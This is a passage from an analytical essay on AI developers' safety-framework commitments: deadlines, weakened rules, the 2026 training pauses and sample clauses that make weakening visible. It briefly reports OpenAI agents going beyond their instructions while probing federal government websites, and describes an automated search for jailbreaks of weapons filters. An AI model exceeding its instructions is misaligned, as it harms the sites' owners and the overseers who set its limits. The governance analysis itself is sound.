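| 53% | 16 | IBM |
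| 50% | 15 | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | 13 | Cohere |
| 37% | 11 | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | 4 | Apple |

The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but its breakdown supports 17%. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two companies can have met only one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48.

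The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and met most of the indicators automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

Wang and colleagues in effect replaced the missing due dates with a single cut-off at the end of 2024. By then the first signatories had had about 17 months to act and Apple only about five, which may explain some of Apple's low score. The scores are good evidence of how much each company had disclosed by that date, but they can't show that any company was late. They also reveal little about how well a company did the work, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against it.

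### "Soon", "at release" and "preview"

In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it planned to publish more about its testing methods "in the near future". The sentence was still on its website in May 2026, 588 days later. Anthropic has since published a great deal about its tests, and some of it may be what the company meant. Because the sentence gave no date or title for the planned publication, nobody can say whether or when the company kept its promise.

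Vague wording doesn't always lead to delay. Anthropic promised to publish its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "shortly after the launch" (the report's wording), and it kept that promise by publishing five days after the launch. But if the report had taken five weeks, a critic would have had little basis for saying that Anthropic broke its promise, because "shortly" sets no deadline.

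A promise to publish a safety report "at release" is ambiguous when a company releases a model in stages. Suppose a developer makes this promise, then gives a new model to its staff on March 1, to 500 outside testers on March 10, to paying customers on April 1 and to everyone on May 1. If it publishes the report on April 8, the report is 38 days late, 29 days late, 7 days late or 23 days early, depending on which stage counts as release.

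A company can also call a model a preview and argue that it hasn't been released yet. Google labelled the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". The label is a poor excuse for a missing report, because other previews have come with one. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" in the first line of its system card, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The checker's register should state which stage counts as release. A sensible default is the first day that anyone outside the company can use the model.

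Outsiders may be unable to check even an exact deadline if it runs from a decision the developer makes in private. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company revealed a model that might meet this test, called Model 2, which its staff "heavily used". Outsiders don't know when Anthropic assessed Model 2 against the test or what it concluded, so they can't tell whether it met the deadline or whether the 30 days ever started.

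Some commitments include a deadline that no one is obliged to meet. Anthropic promises to "ask" the outside reviewers of a Risk Report to comment within 30 days. A review that took three months would not break that promise, provided Anthropic had asked.

### Three days late, three months longer

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late, and said the extra time had let staff draw out more of the model's ability. Version 2.0 of the policy, published the same day, extended the interval to six months.

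The extension was about thirty times as long as the overrun. Anthropic argued that the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That is plausible, since a rushed test can underestimate what a model can do. But a round of testing that would have been two months late under the old rule is now on time, so anyone who checks only whether Anthropic meets its current deadlines would see an improvement. The register should keep the old interval beside the new one.

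### Anthropic's dates in 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months. It also set dated goals in its Roadmap. The Roadmap is not binding, but it is the best test any of these companies offers of whether it meets its deadlines. The table lists the reports together with the goals in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed or changed.

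| Promise or goal | Due | What happened | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Risk Report | Aug 24, 2026 | Published Aug 14 | 10 early |
| Internal report on how long to keep customer data | Apr 1, 2026 | Finished Mar 29 | 3 early |
| Set a follow-up goal on data, or announce that there won't be one | May 11, 2026 | Announced May 5 that there won't be one | 6 early |
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | Apr 1, 2026 | Finished "by April 2nd" | 0 or 1 |
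| Phase 1 of a project on extreme security | May 15, then Sept 30, 2026 | Declared complete as of Sept 30 | 138 by the first date, 0 by the second |
| Prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights | Sept 30, 2026 | Declared complete as of Sept 30 | 0 |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete July 8 | 7 at most |
| Oversight of training under Claude's Constitution | Oct 1, 2026 | Retired Oct 19, partly done | Not fully delivered |
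| Automated search for jailbreaks | Jan 1, 2027 | Finished Oct 6, 2026 | 87 early |

So far Anthropic has kept its promise on Risk Reports. The first came out in February 2026 with version 3.0, which took effect on the 24th, and the second followed 171 days later, on August 14. The second report's cut-off was July 15, so it was already 30 days out of date when it was published. That is the longest gap allowed under a rule Anthropic had introduced a week before the cut-off. Mowshowitz writes that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while". The third report is due by February 14, 2027.

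Anthropic's best result is on its jailbreak goal. The company had promised an internal method that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It tested the method on eight questions against three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the test Anthropic describes covers only biological ones. Anthropic judged the result itself and plans to publish more detail.

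Phase 1 of the security project shows why the original date should stay in the register. Ten days before the phase was due, Anthropic extended the deadline by four and a half months, explaining that it wanted to put the staff on more urgent security work, which is a respectable reason. When it declared the phase complete, it wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" but had not focused on physical security, which was part of the project's original description. Phase 1 required only an inventory and a first analysis of costs and timelines, and Anthropic went beyond that in some respects, such as building prototypes.

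The Constitution is Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data against it and to thoroughly test its own arguments about alignment. In October it reported that the data checks had found nothing its other reviews weren't already catching, so it no longer ran them routinely. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments "not as extensively as we had intended". It then retired the goal, 18 days after the due date. A checker should record the goal as partly missed, even though "retired" is an accurate label, and see whether the next Risk Report discusses it.

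In the same goal, Anthropic had also promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed the starting point to the deployment of a model trained on the new version. The period is still 90 days, but it now starts later because training takes time.

Most of this checking is possible because the Anthropic (2026) Roadmap logs a date and a reason for each change, even the correction of a mistyped deadline. A few dates are still uncertain. For example, the entry for the policy proposals records when Anthropic decided that an existing document fulfilled the goal, but not when it published that document.

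### What the other developers owed in 2026

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI seem to have made no framework promises with a calendar date in 2026. OpenAI's expected update was tied to an event, which occurred on September 1, when the company rated Astra Critical. Seventy days later, on November 10, its safety page still had no new framework. Since OpenAI wrote only that it "expected" to make the update, this entry counts as a missed expectation rather than a broken promise.

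Google and Meta both published new frameworks in April. In its framework of December 30, 2025 (the file name has December 31), xAI wrote only that it planned to "continuously review and adjust" the text. The next version, xAI (2026), took effect on June 30, exactly six months later. xAI had not promised any interval, so it would not have missed a deadline even if it had waited three years.

Nearly all the remaining dates are therefore Anthropic's. A policy proposal on embedded evaluators is due on December 15, 2026. Goals for automated investigation of attacks and central records of all critical AI development work are due on January 1, 2027. By January 15, Anthropic is due to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it has decided against one, so it will miss that date only if it publishes neither. By July 1, it aims to have made a "strong majority"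 of a list of security improvements. This goal is the hardest to judge, so a checker should write down now what share of the list counts as a strong majority.

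## Telling a justified revision from an evasion

Comparing versions and keeping a register of dates will show that a developer has lowered a requirement, but not why. Outsiders have only the text, the dates and the company's explanation, so they can rarely prove a motive, but they can still ask seven questions.

1. Did the change come just before the old text would have required something costly? The date is easy to find but hard to interpret. A company often learns most about a risk in the weeks before a release, so a fair-minded one will sometimes change its rules then. A late change does leave outsiders no time to object, which is a cost whatever the motive.
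2. Does the new text demand less? Comparing the nine parts of the promise answers this, but it can't show whether the old demand was worth keeping.
3. Did the company announce and explain the change? Silence is a bad sign, because a company with a good reason has little cause to hide it. An explanation is weaker evidence the other way, since a company can write a good one for a decision it made on other grounds.
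4. Does the company have new evidence, such as a test result or an incident? If its reason was already available when it wrote the old text, the checker should ask what else has changed. Some evidence is confidential, so finding none in public doesn't prove that there is none.
5. Did the company add something of equal value? This shows whether the public is better or worse protected overall. It is a matter of judgement when the new item is of a different kind, such as a report in place of a safeguard.
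6. Who approved the change? Approval means more when it comes from people who don't report to the chief executive. Outsiders seldom know what those people read or whether anyone argued against the change.
7. Would the company have failed the old version? This is the most revealing question, and usually the hardest to answer from outside. Even a clear yes doesn't prove an evasion, because trying to follow a rule is also how a company finds out that the rule is bad.

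Several bad answers together can make an evasion likely, even if each is weak evidence alone. The percentages in this example are invented, and nobody has real ones. Suppose that justified revisions and evasions are equally common, and that 30% of justified revisions and 60% of evasions come in the last month before the old rule applies. A last-month revision is then an evasion two times out of three. If 20% of justified revisions and 60% of evasions also lack a proper explanation, a revision that is both late and unexplained is an evasion about 86% of the time. This calculation treats the two signs as independent, which overstates the combined evidence, because a company that changes a rule in a hurry may be too rushed to explain it well.

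### Six revisions compared

| Question | Anthropic halves how often it tests (Oct 2024) | Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledge (Feb 2025) | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion (Apr 2025) | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard (May 2025) | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause (Feb 2026) | Anthropic postpones a security goal (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
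| Just before the old text would have cost something? | Just after | Not known | One risk level away from a blocked release | 8 days before | Some months before | 10 days before |
| Demands less? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 138 days |
| Announced and explained? | Yes, along with the missed deadline | Yes, but the reason hardly covers surveillance | Yes, but without applying its criteria one by one | Yes, but as a "minor revision" | Yes, at length | Yes |
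| New evidence? | Its own experience of rushed tests | None cited | None cited | None cited | Some, on how hard the safeguards are | None; a change of priorities |
| Equal value added? | Partly: a fuller argument about each model | No | Partly: rules for customers, misuse investigations | No | Partly: Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Partly: other security work |
| Who approved it? | The board | Google itself | Leadership | The board | The chief executive and the board | Anthropic itself |
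| Would it have failed the old version? | It had, by 3 days | Not known | Not yet | Not known | Perhaps by late 2026, unless it used its exception | Probably |
| Verdict | Probably justified | Not justified for surveillance | Doubtful | Unresolved | Open, but a large loss | Justified |

Timing alone proves little about whether a revision is justified. Anthropic made both changes to its security rules within days of when the old text would have applied. When it postponed the security goal, it logged the old and new dates and later reported what it had finished and what it had left out, so outsiders can see the effect of the delay. They can't see the effect of the insider exclusion, because Anthropic has not said how many employees it covers.

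The longer testing interval seems justified, even though Anthropic adopted it just after breaking the old rule. The company disclosed the miss itself, the overrun was tiny, and the reason it gave was about how to measure a danger well, a kind of rule that ought to change with experience. The change would be harder to defend if Anthropic's later tests had turned out no more thorough than the rushed ones.

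The change to the pause promise is the hardest to judge. Anthropic explained it more fully than any of the other five changes and offered the most in return, but Risk Reports and a Roadmap don't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. GovAI points out that both also rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of itself. GovAI lists some fairly undemanding promises Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a set capability level. Including them would have given the fifth question a better answer.

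### The pressure to find a model safe

Karnofsky's main argument for the 2026 revision is that a strict trigger biases the assessment of whether it has been met. If a company must stop work for years once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, everyone who contributes to the assessment has a reason to find that the model hasn't. The public then gets a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the old policy's higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the company's models against state-backed attackers that quickly without a pause or something close to one.

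He also describes a long period in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused as soon as it could no longer show that the risk was low would have had trouble persuading anyone else to join it.

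Karnofsky concludes that a requirement works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon, which needed many teams to cooperate, including some with other priorities. He thinks the company would not have managed it without a policy requiring it. His account is good evidence that written requirements change what a company does, particularly because he led the work on loosening Anthropic's.

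The record supports part of the argument. Anthropic's one-sided staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is what one would expect from a company that wanted a particular answer. But harsh consequences do not seem to be the whole problem. By August 2026, crossing the research threshold would have triggered little more than an outside review, yet Anthropic's public report still left out the company's own view that AI might already have doubled the speed of its research. Embarrassment or fear of regulators can also distort an assessment.

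OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests the opposite. The company rated the model Critical even though its framework requires a halt at that level. By then it had listed safeguards it could provide, so the rating didn't mean stopping for years. That fits Karnofsky's advice to set achievable requirements better than the case for removing the halt. The argument about incentives is also at least as good a reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

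### Is an honest lower promise better?

GovAI prefers an honest, weaker promise to a stronger one that a company won't keep, because it doubts that Anthropic would have paused. Karnofsky adds that legislators ought to know which precautions companies won't take alone. Legislators who believe that every developer will stop at the danger point have less reason to require it by law.

A company could make the same argument about any promise it finds inconvenient, because once it has decided not to do something, dropping the promise is always more honest than keeping it on paper. The argument justifies being truthful about the decision, but not the decision itself. The smaller promise is better only if the company keeps it when it too becomes inconvenient.

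Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard safety policies that became inconvenient. So far the prediction has held up better for future safeguards than for existing ones. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level before reaching the current one, and later its general promise to pause, but it kept the ASL-3 protections it had already built. OpenAI's removal of its yearly safety drills is a small exception. A promise about a safeguard that doesn't exist yet probably deserves less weight, especially if nobody knows what the safeguard will cost.

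Defenders of late revisions can reasonably argue that when a risk is poorly understood in advance, the best information arrives near the moment of decision, and sometimes shows that a lower safety standard is enough. Even an impartial company would therefore sometimes lower its standard at the last minute. But a company biased toward the answer it needed would do the same, and its staff might sincerely believe they were being impartial, so outsiders would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

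Looking at all of a company's late changes together helps a little. New information should sometimes make a rule stricter, so if every late change loosens one, bias is the likelier explanation. But no developer has made enough late changes for this to be strong evidence. A company that deliberately started with very cautious rules would also loosen them more often than it tightened them, even if it judged each change fairly.

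Justified revisions and evasions are hard to tell apart, so it seems fair to expect the company to explain the change. It knows what it learned and when, and it can publish most of that without much difficulty. If a company loosens a rule shortly before the rule applies and gives no new evidence, outsiders have no reason to trust the new rule more than the old one, though this doesn't prove bad faith.

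### When trackers punish the companies that promise most

A public list of broken promises can make a company look better for having promised less. In the 2026 register of dated promises, four of Anthropic's nine entries were late, possibly late, postponed or only partly delivered. xAI has no entries because it set no dates. Counting only failures would rank xAI above Anthropic, although Anthropic has told the public far more about what it plans to do and when.

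Such a ranking would encourage companies to promise less, or to make promises that nobody can check. It could also discourage them from admitting mistakes. Outsiders know about the late round of tests in 2024 because Anthropic reported it. A company that expects bad press for every admission may stop looking for its own mistakes.

Trackers can avoid most of this by giving each company one of three marks for every safeguard that matters: it promised nothing, it promised but hasn't delivered, or it delivered. A broken promise then counts as no worse than silence. Wang and colleagues scored the White House pledges in a similar way, giving zero to a company that had disclosed nothing. But a vague promise earns the same middle mark as an exact one, so a tracker would have to grade the wording first and give no credit for promises qualified by "may" or "where feasible".

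It isn't clear how much public criticism deters companies from making promises. Karnofsky says his experience with the old policy made him want fewer commitments, but he attributes this to the burden of following rules that no longer made sense, not the embarrassment of breaking them. Anthropic also depends on embarrassment to make its Roadmap work. According to GovAI, the company says missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on it, which can only happen if people notice and say so.

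Praise can work as an incentive too. Amodei writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that after a few did, those companies became much more interested in the practices. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is believable, and it suggests that trackers should record kept promises as prominently as broken ones.

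### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, which gives some evidence of how much a written promise matters.

OpenAI paused training in several steps. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Partial pauses of work on Astra followed in August, when *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources to safety.

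In late September OpenAI announced another halt, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates this pause from September 20 to October 1, so it may have begun several days before the public heard about it. On September 28 the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

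The August pauses have the clearest link to a published commitment. OpenAI attributed its measures that month to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The second reason is a trigger in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) says that the company's steps followed the framework's rules, and reports that it had also tightened its controls in June, when its models were nearing the top level for biology. The framework seems to have influenced what OpenAI did, even if OpenAI read it generously.

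The September decisions are harder to connect to the framework's text. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical by then, so the framework required sufficient safeguards during development, and OpenAI could have cited that requirement. Instead, in the statement that Condon quotes, it said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", without specifying them. Jain's "bar" may be the one in the framework or a separate internal standard.

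News reports differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. But Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That will presumably delay the model's release too, but the quoted passage doesn't mention holding back any model that Anthropic has already trained, so "delayed training" is the accurate description.

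Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already switched and that more than 100 others were following.

None of Anthropic's published commitments appears to have required the delay. Its policy promises a delay only if the company has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to claim, and nobody has shown that all the close competitors have strong safeguards. He calls the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral, and says the delay was not a response to any incident. The delay does fit what Amodei (2026) had argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers must slow down so that work on preventing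 risks can keep up.

Nine months after Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, it delayed a major training run, so a company can pause without having promised to. The delay also weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for removing the promise, which was that stopping alone would achieve little and cost a great deal. Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay and evidently still thought it worthwhile. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading proves little, especially as Nolan reports that rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the weekend, but investors don't seem to have been alarmed. A six-week delay shows little, however, about the effects of a pause of several years, which is what Karnofsky feared.

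The same announcement also shows the limits of voluntary restraint. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own. The delay came when the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown and protesters had recently gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters. Outsiders cannot tell how much that pressure contributed, or whether Anthropic would do the same without it, as a written promise is supposed to ensure.

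Outsiders also have no way to tell when the pause should end. OpenAI's framework at least gave them something to compare with its conduct in August. Anthropic says it delayed training to meet a higher standard of alignment and security, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But Amodei doesn't define that standard in the passage announcing the delay. A checker can enter January in the register, but not what would count as delivery. If training starts on time, outsiders won't know whether Anthropic met its standard or lowered it.

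## Drafting a commitment so that weakening shows

Anthropic could have reduced that uncertainty by naming the test it had to pass before training could start. Researchers who run clinical trials and companies that publish financial accounts face a similar temptation to choose the measure after seeing the result. Both fields have rules against doing this without disclosing it, and their experience is a useful guide to what careful drafting can achieve.

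### Switched outcomes in clinical trials

A clinical trial measures outcomes, such as deaths or blood pressure after six months. If researchers measure many and report only the best result, a useless drug can look effective. With 20 independent outcomes and the usual 5% standard for a significant result, a drug that does nothing has a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one. Researchers are therefore supposed to list their outcomes in a public registry, with a date, before the trial starts.

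In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether leading medical journals hold researchers to these lists. For all 67 trials that five journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the reported outcomes with those set before the trial began. They accepted any change that the report declared, because researchers often have good reasons to change outcomes.

Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) still had discrepancies. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes not declared as new, about five per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 letters, with a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

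The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents. This took the team one to seven hours per trial. Both journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although the reports included unplanned ones. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones. That is true, but CONSORT, the reporting guideline that all five journals were listed as endorsing, allows changes as long as authors declare and explain them. Under the current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), authors should still report important changes "with reason".

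Twenty teams of trial authors replied to the published letters. In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some teams cited plans that nobody outside the trial could read, and others said that trials are hard work. Some argued that it was enough to settle the outcomes before anyone saw the data. That argument has some force, because researchers who haven't seen the results can't pick the outcome that looks best. But readers can judge the argument only if they know that the outcomes changed.

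Researchers can also edit the registry entry and then publish a paper that matches the edited version. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined old registry versions for trials at German university medical centres. In a sample of 292 trials, researchers had changed a primary outcome in 161, and only two of the resulting papers disclosed it. In 41 trials the paper matched the latest entry, so only the older versions revealed the change. Most of these changes were minor, but 13 were major, such as adding or dropping an outcome. Someone who compares a system card only with the developer's current framework could miss a change in the same way.

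Vague plans are even harder to check. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of gastroenterology and hepatology trials, excluded 27 of 312 registered trials because their primary outcomes were too imprecise to compare. Of the other 285, 76 had a major discrepancy, most often in the timing of the measurement. The 27 excluded trials couldn't be counted as discrepancies because they were too vague, just as a developer that promises only to test "appropriately" can't easily break its promise.

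Trial registration has made outcome switching easier to detect but hasn't ended it. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which the median rate of discrepancies in primary outcomes was 31%. Reporting guidelines may help somewhat. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items, though the review couldn't prove that the guideline was the cause.

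### Restated accounts

Accounting rules require more than disclosure. The International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* allows a company to change an accounting policy only if another standard requires the change or if the change gives readers reliable and more relevant information. A company that changes a policy voluntarily must explain why the new one is better and restate earlier figures as if the new policy had always applied.

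Suppose a company reported a profit of $100 million last year, then changes its accounting policy and reports $120 million this year. Profit appears to have grown 20%, but if last year's profit would have been $112 million under the new policy, the real growth is about 7%. An earlier version of the standard also let companies put the whole adjustment into the current year's profit, according to the board's reasons as reproduced by XRB, New Zealand's accounting standards body. The board removed that option.

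Under the standard, a company doesn't have to restate figures if it can't do so after every reasonable effort, for example because nobody collected the data at the time. It also doesn't have to restate when it only changes an estimate, such as how much of its debt customers will fail to repay. If it is hard to tell a change of policy from a change of estimate, the company treats it as a change of estimate and so doesn't have to restate. A safety framework should do the opposite and count doubtful cases, such as Anthropic's April 2026 clarifications, as changes of substance.

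Several practices from the two fields would work in a safety framework: keeping a dated original, giving a reason for each change, and comparing old and new results on the same basis. Other features would not transfer so well. Developers keep their frameworks on their own websites, not in a registry run by an outside body like those used for trials. Unlike a trial, a framework has no planned end, and it covers models that nobody has designed yet. Accountants can express every adjustment in money, but there is no common unit for judging whether a new report makes up for a missing safeguard. To restate old results under a new threshold, a developer would also have to keep its test data and sometimes the old models.

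### Fixing what the promise means

The sample clauses below use an invented developer and illustrative numbers. A threshold is easiest to check if it specifies a test, its version and a score.

> We will not release a model that solves 50% or more of the 60 tasks in Cyber Test 2.1 unless the safeguards in Annex B are in place. A model solves a task if it succeeds in at least one of ten attempts.

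xAI's limit on dishonesty worked in this way, because anyone could see that 71.9% was more than 50%. The version matters because xAI later listed a test with a slightly different name. The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will score about 20% with one attempt and about 89% with ten.

The August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets a numerical threshold for cyberattacks, though METR doesn't present this template as its ideal. A model reaches the threshold by solving, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This is much firmer than "significant help to attackers", but it doesn't specify which challenges to use, so a developer could choose ones its model does badly on.

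A test can also stop being useful, and the text should state what happens then.

> If we cannot run the test, or decide that passing it no longer shows that a model is dangerous, we will treat the model as having crossed the threshold until we publish a replacement test and the model's score on it.

This clause would have applied to Claude Opus 4.6, because most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated. Treating the model as over the threshold would probably have added little work, since Anthropic was already writing the misalignment risk reports this would have required. Halting by default would have been much more disruptive, for a model that was probably safe. A drafter can limit the harm from false alarms by making the default an extra safeguard or a report.

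Undefined terms gave Google and xAI room to argue that a rule didn't apply to a particular model.

> "Release" means the first day anyone outside the company, other than testers under contract, can use a model, whatever we call it. A "material increase" is a gain of 10 percentage points, or a halving of the error rate, on any benchmark in Annex A over the last version we tested in full.

Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 53 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the model Google had tested in November. Under this definition, Google could have relied on existing tests only if it had fully tested an earlier Deep Think with a similar score. The error rate matters near the top of the scale, where a model that improves from 92% to 98% gains only six points but makes a quarter as many mistakes. Measuring from the last full test also prevents a developer from releasing a series of nine-point improvements without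 another full test. Some of the required testing will be unnecessary, since a model can get much better at puzzles without becoming more dangerous.

"New model" is harder to define. In the November version of its template, METR follows European guidelines and treats everything built from one large pretraining run as the same model. This definition is clear, but it would have supported Google's argument that Deep Think was not a new model. The template therefore also lists events that call for lighter tests of an existing model, including each doubling of effective computing power, each phase of later training, and access to new tools. A drafter who defines "new model" needs a similar list.

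Dates should be specific, and a missed date should stay on the page.

> We will publish the report by March 15, 2027. If we miss this date, we will post a notice that day with a new date and keep both dates on the page.

Under this clause, Anthropic's plan to publish more about its tests "in the near future" could not have been delayed for 588 days without a visible notice. If the timing depends on an event, the clause can set the deadline a fixed number of days after it. OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. If it had promised an update no later than 14 days after its first Critical rating, the new text would have been due on September 15, 2026. Deadlines can encourage hasty work, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing interval, so the clause might let a developer publish a partial report with a list of what is missing.

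The text should also name who decides and require that person to publish the decision.

> The Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and publishes a notice with the decision, its date and the main evidence within seven days. If the chief executive overrules the decision, the notice will include that fact.

Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", but it doesn't promise to publish them. If it did, outsiders would know whether it had assessed its internal Model 2 and when the 30-day deadline began. When staff report a breach that is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic promises to notify the board but only "may" tell the public. Publishing a named official's decisions would give outsiders a dated record to examine, although naming the official puts that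 person under pressure from colleagues and doesn't make the decisions correct.

### Making changes visible

A competitor clause is easier to monitor if it has no effect until the developer invokes it in public.

> We may lower a safeguard because of another developer's conduct only after publishing a notice that names the safeguard, the developer and our evidence. The notice expires after 90 days unless we renew it.

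At OpenAI, this would cover formal uses of the competitor clause and any allowance the Safety Advisory Group makes for competitors' models. The sample clause works only if the stronger safeguard is the default, which it no longer is in Anthropic's policy. The main drawback is that evidence about a competitor may be confidential, and a public accusation could lead to a lawsuit. The clause could let the developer withhold the competitor's name but still require it to disclose that it has lowered a safeguard.

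Every new version should come with a redline and reasons.

> With each new version, we will publish a marked comparison with the previous one and a reason for every substantive change. If we rewrite the document completely, we will list every promise in the old version and explain what happened to it. A change we do not list has no effect.

The clause's last sentence matters most, because it stops a change from taking effect until the developer lists it. OpenAI left its weaker promise on outside audits out of its 2025 change log, so the 2023 promise would have stayed in force. Anthropic's new baseline for measuring the pace of AI progress would also have had no effect until the company listed it. Requiring developers to record changes isn't enough unless they also have to explain them. In its changelog for version 3.3, Anthropic writes only that it "refines our approach to off-cycle updates",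 without explaining how or why. A developer can also bury an important change in a long list of trivial ones, so it would help to put changes that lower a requirement at the top.

A notice period gives outsiders time to object.

> A change that lowers a requirement takes effect 60 days after we publish it. If it is unclear whether a change lowers a requirement, we will assume that it does.

Anthropic doesn't promise any advance notice. Under a 60-day notice rule, the wider exclusion of insiders it introduced on May 14, 2025 would have started on July 13, well after the release of Claude Opus 4. The research threshold it revised on July 8, 2026 would have started on September 6, after the August Risk Report. Accounting has a milder rule that requires a company to disclose a new standard it hasn't yet applied and what it knows about the likely effects. A notice period would also keep a faulty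 rule in force for two more months. An emergency exception would help, provided the developer has to publish its reason each time it uses one.

Even if it gives notice, a developer could change the rules while training a model, so the old text should still apply to that model.

> The version in force when a model's pretraining begins governs that model until 12 months after its release. Stricter requirements in later versions also apply. We will publish the pretraining start date in the model's system card.

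Researchers who check trials do something similar. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* compared each paper with the original registered outcomes, rather than the current ones, where it could. OpenAI published its 2025 framework on April 15 and its system card for o3 and o4-mini the next day. It must have begun training both models earlier, so under this clause its 2023 promises about audits and fine-tuned test versions would still have covered them. The drawback is that staff must track several versions at once. Without the sentence about stricter requirements, a developer could also start a training run early to stay under an easy version.

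Finally, a developer that changes a threshold can report against both versions for a while.

> For 12 months after we change a threshold, we will report every model's result against the old threshold and the new one.

A commitment can require the developer to keep reporting against the old wording for a year after changing it. Anthropic would then have had to apply the wording from before July as well as the new wording in its August 2026 Risk Report. It would also have had to keep reporting until February 2027 on whether its models could replace an entry-level researcher, the threshold it dropped in version 3.0. Testing against two thresholds takes extra work, and some old thresholds should be dropped, but a year of overlap lets outsiders judge whether dropping a particular one was justified.

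### What strict wording costs

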